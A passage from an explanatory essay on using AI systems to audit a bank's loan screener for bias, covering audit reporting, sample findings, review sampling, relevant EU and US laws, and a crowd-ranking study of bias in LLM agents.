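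A rejected applicant who challenges the audit probably wants a person to review their application again. A community group may object to the criterion the audit used. The bank needs a way to handle both kinds of challenge, and the person who decides them shouldn't be the one who approved the original finding. The AI auditor shouldn't decide them either, since it may repeat any mistake it made.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the audited organisation but does not require the auditor to publish it. Galdon Clavell (2023) argues in *Checklist for AI Auditing*, written for a European Data Protection Board programme, that every audit should result in a public document. The checklist recommends an internal report with the problems and fixes, a public report that proposes when and how to repeat the audit, and periodic follow-ups. With two reports, the bank could keep applicants'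 details in the internal one.

Careful reporting also makes an unwelcome finding harder to dismiss. Diakopoulos points out that an organisation has less room to dispute what an audit's result means for its accountability if it can't attack the audit's methods.

### A sample finding

Suppose the loan screener passes the test for religious bias. A usable finding might read:

> Version 3.2 of the personal-loan screener met the bank's criterion on religion in tests from 2 to 6 November 2026. The AI auditor submitted 2,500 past applications in two versions each, one mentioning a minority religion and one the majority religion. The screener approved only the majority version in 30 pairs and only the minority version in 20, so approval rates differed by 0.4 percentage points (±0.6). Decisions differed in 2.0% of pairs, compared with 1.2% when the auditor submitted an identical application twice,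 a difference of 0.8 points (±0.7). Both results are within the bank's limit of 2 points, even with the margin of error included. In validation, the auditor detected 37 of 40 planted biases of 3 points and raised 2 false alarms in 40 tests without a bias. Annex B gives the auditor's model version and instructions. The bank controls the auditor and could alter the logs. The audit didn't cover other loan products, indirect effects such as those of postcodes, or applications that an earlier rule rejects. Helen Marsh, head of model risk, read all 50 pairs with different decisions and 100 of the others, and is responsible for this finding. Anyone can challenge it through the complaints office, which will assign a reviewer from outside Marsh's team.

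The bank's marketing department might prefer this version:

> An independent AI auditor tested our loan screener on 2,500 applications and found no religious discrimination. The screener is fair and complies with the EU AI Act.

Only the number of applications is right. The bank controls the auditor, so the auditor isn't independent. The test also doesn't support the claim of "no religious discrimination". Decisions differed in 50 pairs when the applicant's religion changed and in 30 when nothing changed, so religion probably affected about 20 decisions. That is within the bank's tolerance, but each of those applicants would have a reasonable complaint.

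"Fair" is too broad for a test of one attribute in one loan product, and the auditor didn't test compliance with any article of the Act. The short version is also unsigned, and because it omits the version number, the bank could keep using it after replacing the screener.

### Matching the checks to the use

The same finding may be good enough for one purpose and not for another. A reasonable scale would be:

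| Use of the result | Main danger | What people should re-check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal triage, such as choosing which records to read | Staff accuse someone because of a false alarm | Every flag before anyone acts on it, and a small random sample of unflagged records |
| A purchase, such as another bank buying the screener | The seller's tests don't match the buyer's applicants or settings | Some of the tests, rerun on the buyer's own applications, and the evidence for every failed or inconclusive finding |
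| A public claim that the screener passed | The public takes a narrow pass as general approval | The tests behind the claim, repeated by an outside reviewer, and a large random sample of unflagged records |
| A legal certificate | An official approval rests on work that nobody competent has checked | Every check that the conclusion depends on, repeated without the AI auditor |

Checking a sample of flagged records shows how many flags are correct, which matters most for triage. A claim that a system passed depends more on checking a sample of unflagged records, because any violations the auditor missed there would make the claim false.

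In the earlier example, an auditor flagged 5,750 of 100,000 records and missed 200 violations among the other 94,250. Checking 400 random flags would take about 33 hours at five minutes each, and would show that 14% were correct, give or take 3 points. Checking the unflagged records takes much more work, since only about one in 470 contains a violation. A random sample of 300 would have a 53% chance of containing none. The bank would need to check about 1,400, which would take about 117 hours, for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

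The bank can find more of the missed violations by checking the records most likely to contain them. Suppose 4,250 of the unflagged records scored just below the auditor's threshold. Reviewers check 500 of them and find 15 violations, which suggests about 130 in that group. They also check 500 of the other 90,000 and find none. The violation rate in this larger group could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 540 violations. Checking the borderline records therefore helps the bank find more violations to fix, but the sample from the larger group limits what it can claim in public.

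A program, not the AI auditor, should draw the random samples. The samples should include enough records from each group the audit is meant to protect.

The same idea applies to a paired test, which has no flags. Marsh read every pair whose decisions differed to see whether the edits had changed something besides religion, and a random sample of the rest to see whether the edits had worked.

### Can an AI-run audit satisfy the law?

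AI systems can do much of the work under the European and American rules below, but a person or organisation has to take legal responsibility for it.

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which checks them against the Act's requirements. Ghanem and Al-Bander explain that under Article 43, either the provider assesses its own system, which the Act calls internal control, or a notified body does. A notified body is an outside organisation that a government has authorised. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, credit scoring systems use internal control, and the provider signs a declaration that makes it responsible for compliance.

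If the bank developed the screener, it could have an AI auditor run the tests and a model like those in AIReg-Bench review the technical file. The bank would still have to sign the declaration and take responsibility for it. Article 43 doesn't mention AI auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that the article has no rule about an auditor sharing components with the audited system, or about whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

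The bank has no duty to complete this assessment yet. The AI Omnibus, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed many of the high-risk rules. The National Law Review reports that the rules for credit assessment and employment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Ghanem and Al-Bander give 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products such as medical devices. Any compliance with these rules that a bank advertises in December 2026 is therefore voluntary.

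The amendment may also make some fairness audits easier. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could help a bank that needs data on applicants' religion to check for indirect discrimination, although the bank should get legal advice on the conditions first.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring tools, so it wouldn't apply to the loan screener. The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group who can judge objectively and impartially. They exclude anyone who helped to develop or use the tool, and anyone with a financial interest in the employer or vendor. An AI system presumably couldn't be the auditor, since it is neither a person nor a group, but the rules don't stop an auditor from using one. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the definition deals only with who controls the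 auditor. An independent firm could apparently audit a hiring tool with the same model that runs it.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported the bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

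Both laws use "AI auditor" to mean a person or organisation that audits AI, not an AI system that audits. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. A covered AI audit is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law.

Under AB 1405, a registered auditor can't audit its own work or have an interest that would impair its independence, though it may accept reasonable payment for the audit. The people it assigns must together have the skills to do the work competently. The auditor must explain the basis for any claims about its methods' accuracy, but it doesn't have to measure that accuracy. The bill doesn't address audits by AI systems. A registered auditor could probably use an AI system for most of the work, as long as competent people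 supervised it and the auditor signed the report.

It is less clear whether the bank's own audit team would have to register. The law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party", but the ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit. If the ban applies to internal teams, they would have trouble meeting the independence rules. The state can adopt regulations, which may settle the question before 2029.

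The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Nobody has to hire one. The company under assessment may pay the organization, but the payment can't depend on the result. Applicants for designation must disclose the technologies and methods they propose to use, which would presumably include an AI auditor, but the law has no specific rule for AI auditors.

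An audit also wouldn't protect the bank from a lawsuit over harm. Under SB 813, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant to such a case but not conclusive. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier draft presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. The final law doesn't include this presumption.

**ISO/IEC 42006**, a 2025 international standard, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which are an organisation's policies and procedures for managing its AI. A certificate would show that the bank has a suitable process, not that its loan screener is fair. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the standard regulates certifiers' impartiality but doesn't cover shared components or evidence that someone could alter. A certifier could therefore meet the standard while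 relying on an AI tool with the same blind spots as the bank's.

### The case for cheap audits, and against them

The main argument for AI-run audits is that they could reach systems nobody checks now. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe audit teams that already use agents to test controls continuously, using all of an organisation's records instead of a sample. A bias search like the one by Arcuschin and colleagues costs a few hundred dollars per model, so even a small lender could afford one after every major update.

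Critics reply that finding problems doesn't fix them, because somebody else has to act on the audit. Diakopoulos also cites the view that some of AI's effects on society can't be audited, for instance because they take a long time to appear. The power test raises a related objection, that a passing result can make a questionable policy look neutral.

Automation could make this worse by producing approvals that nobody has properly assessed. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which found that none of the six largest UK audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality. Those firms have professional standards and a regulator, so a bank running its own AI auditor may well do no better.

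Cheap audits are easiest to justify when they find a problem. If an AI auditor reports that a lender rejects more Sikh applicants, anyone with access can rerun the test and read the applications. A pass is harder to verify, and organisations are more tempted to advertise it. It therefore seems sensible to let them run cheap audits freely to look for faults, but to require a named person's signature before anyone presents a pass as approval.

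Signing should also expose the signer to consequences, which can deter a firm or a professional but not a language model. Under AB 1405, auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

### What affected people can add

An audit may produce more findings than anyone has time to investigate, and the people affected may rank them differently from the auditor. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when members of the public choose.

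The researchers had GPT-5.4 invent everyday decisions based on a US survey of how people spend their time. The model then made each decision while playing 20 characters from each of several racial, gender or political groups. The team kept 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. They had searched for such differences, sometimes making several attempts, so the number doesn't show how common bias is. Two other models made 306 of the same decisions, and the groups came out in the same order in 93% of cases for one and 94% for the other, so the differences weren't peculiar to one model.

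Next, 500 US adults made 8,010 choices between pairs of these 306 cases, each time picking the one that more urgently needed a review for bias. They gave priority to decisions with higher stakes and to cases where every character in a group did the same thing. The size of the gap between groups predicted their priorities only for political groups. An auditor that ranked its findings by the size of the gap would therefore have investigated different cases from the ones these adults chose.

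Participants who saw the same pair made the same choice only 52.9% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Together, though, their choices gave 70 cases a clearly higher or lower priority, compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random.

More seriously, people sometimes accepted stereotypes because they seemed realistic. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it "definitely fits". In another case, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. That case ranked 276th of 306, although the same model repeatedly portrayed non-binary people as avoiding attention.

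The participants were paid online workers, not a sample of the groups portrayed. Alexander and colleagues recommend deliberately including those groups and recording disagreements alongside the rankings. They think crowd rankings should guide further investigation rather than settle whether something is harmful.

The bank could pay a panel of applicants, including people from minority religions, to read the 50 pairs that received different decisions, with names removed. Suppose one rejection cites regular gifts to a temple as careless spending. Eight of the ten panel members find that reasonable, but two Hindu members explain that families plan for these gifts as they do for rent. A majority vote would dismiss their objection, even though the bank can check it against its repayment records. The report should include the objection and the result.
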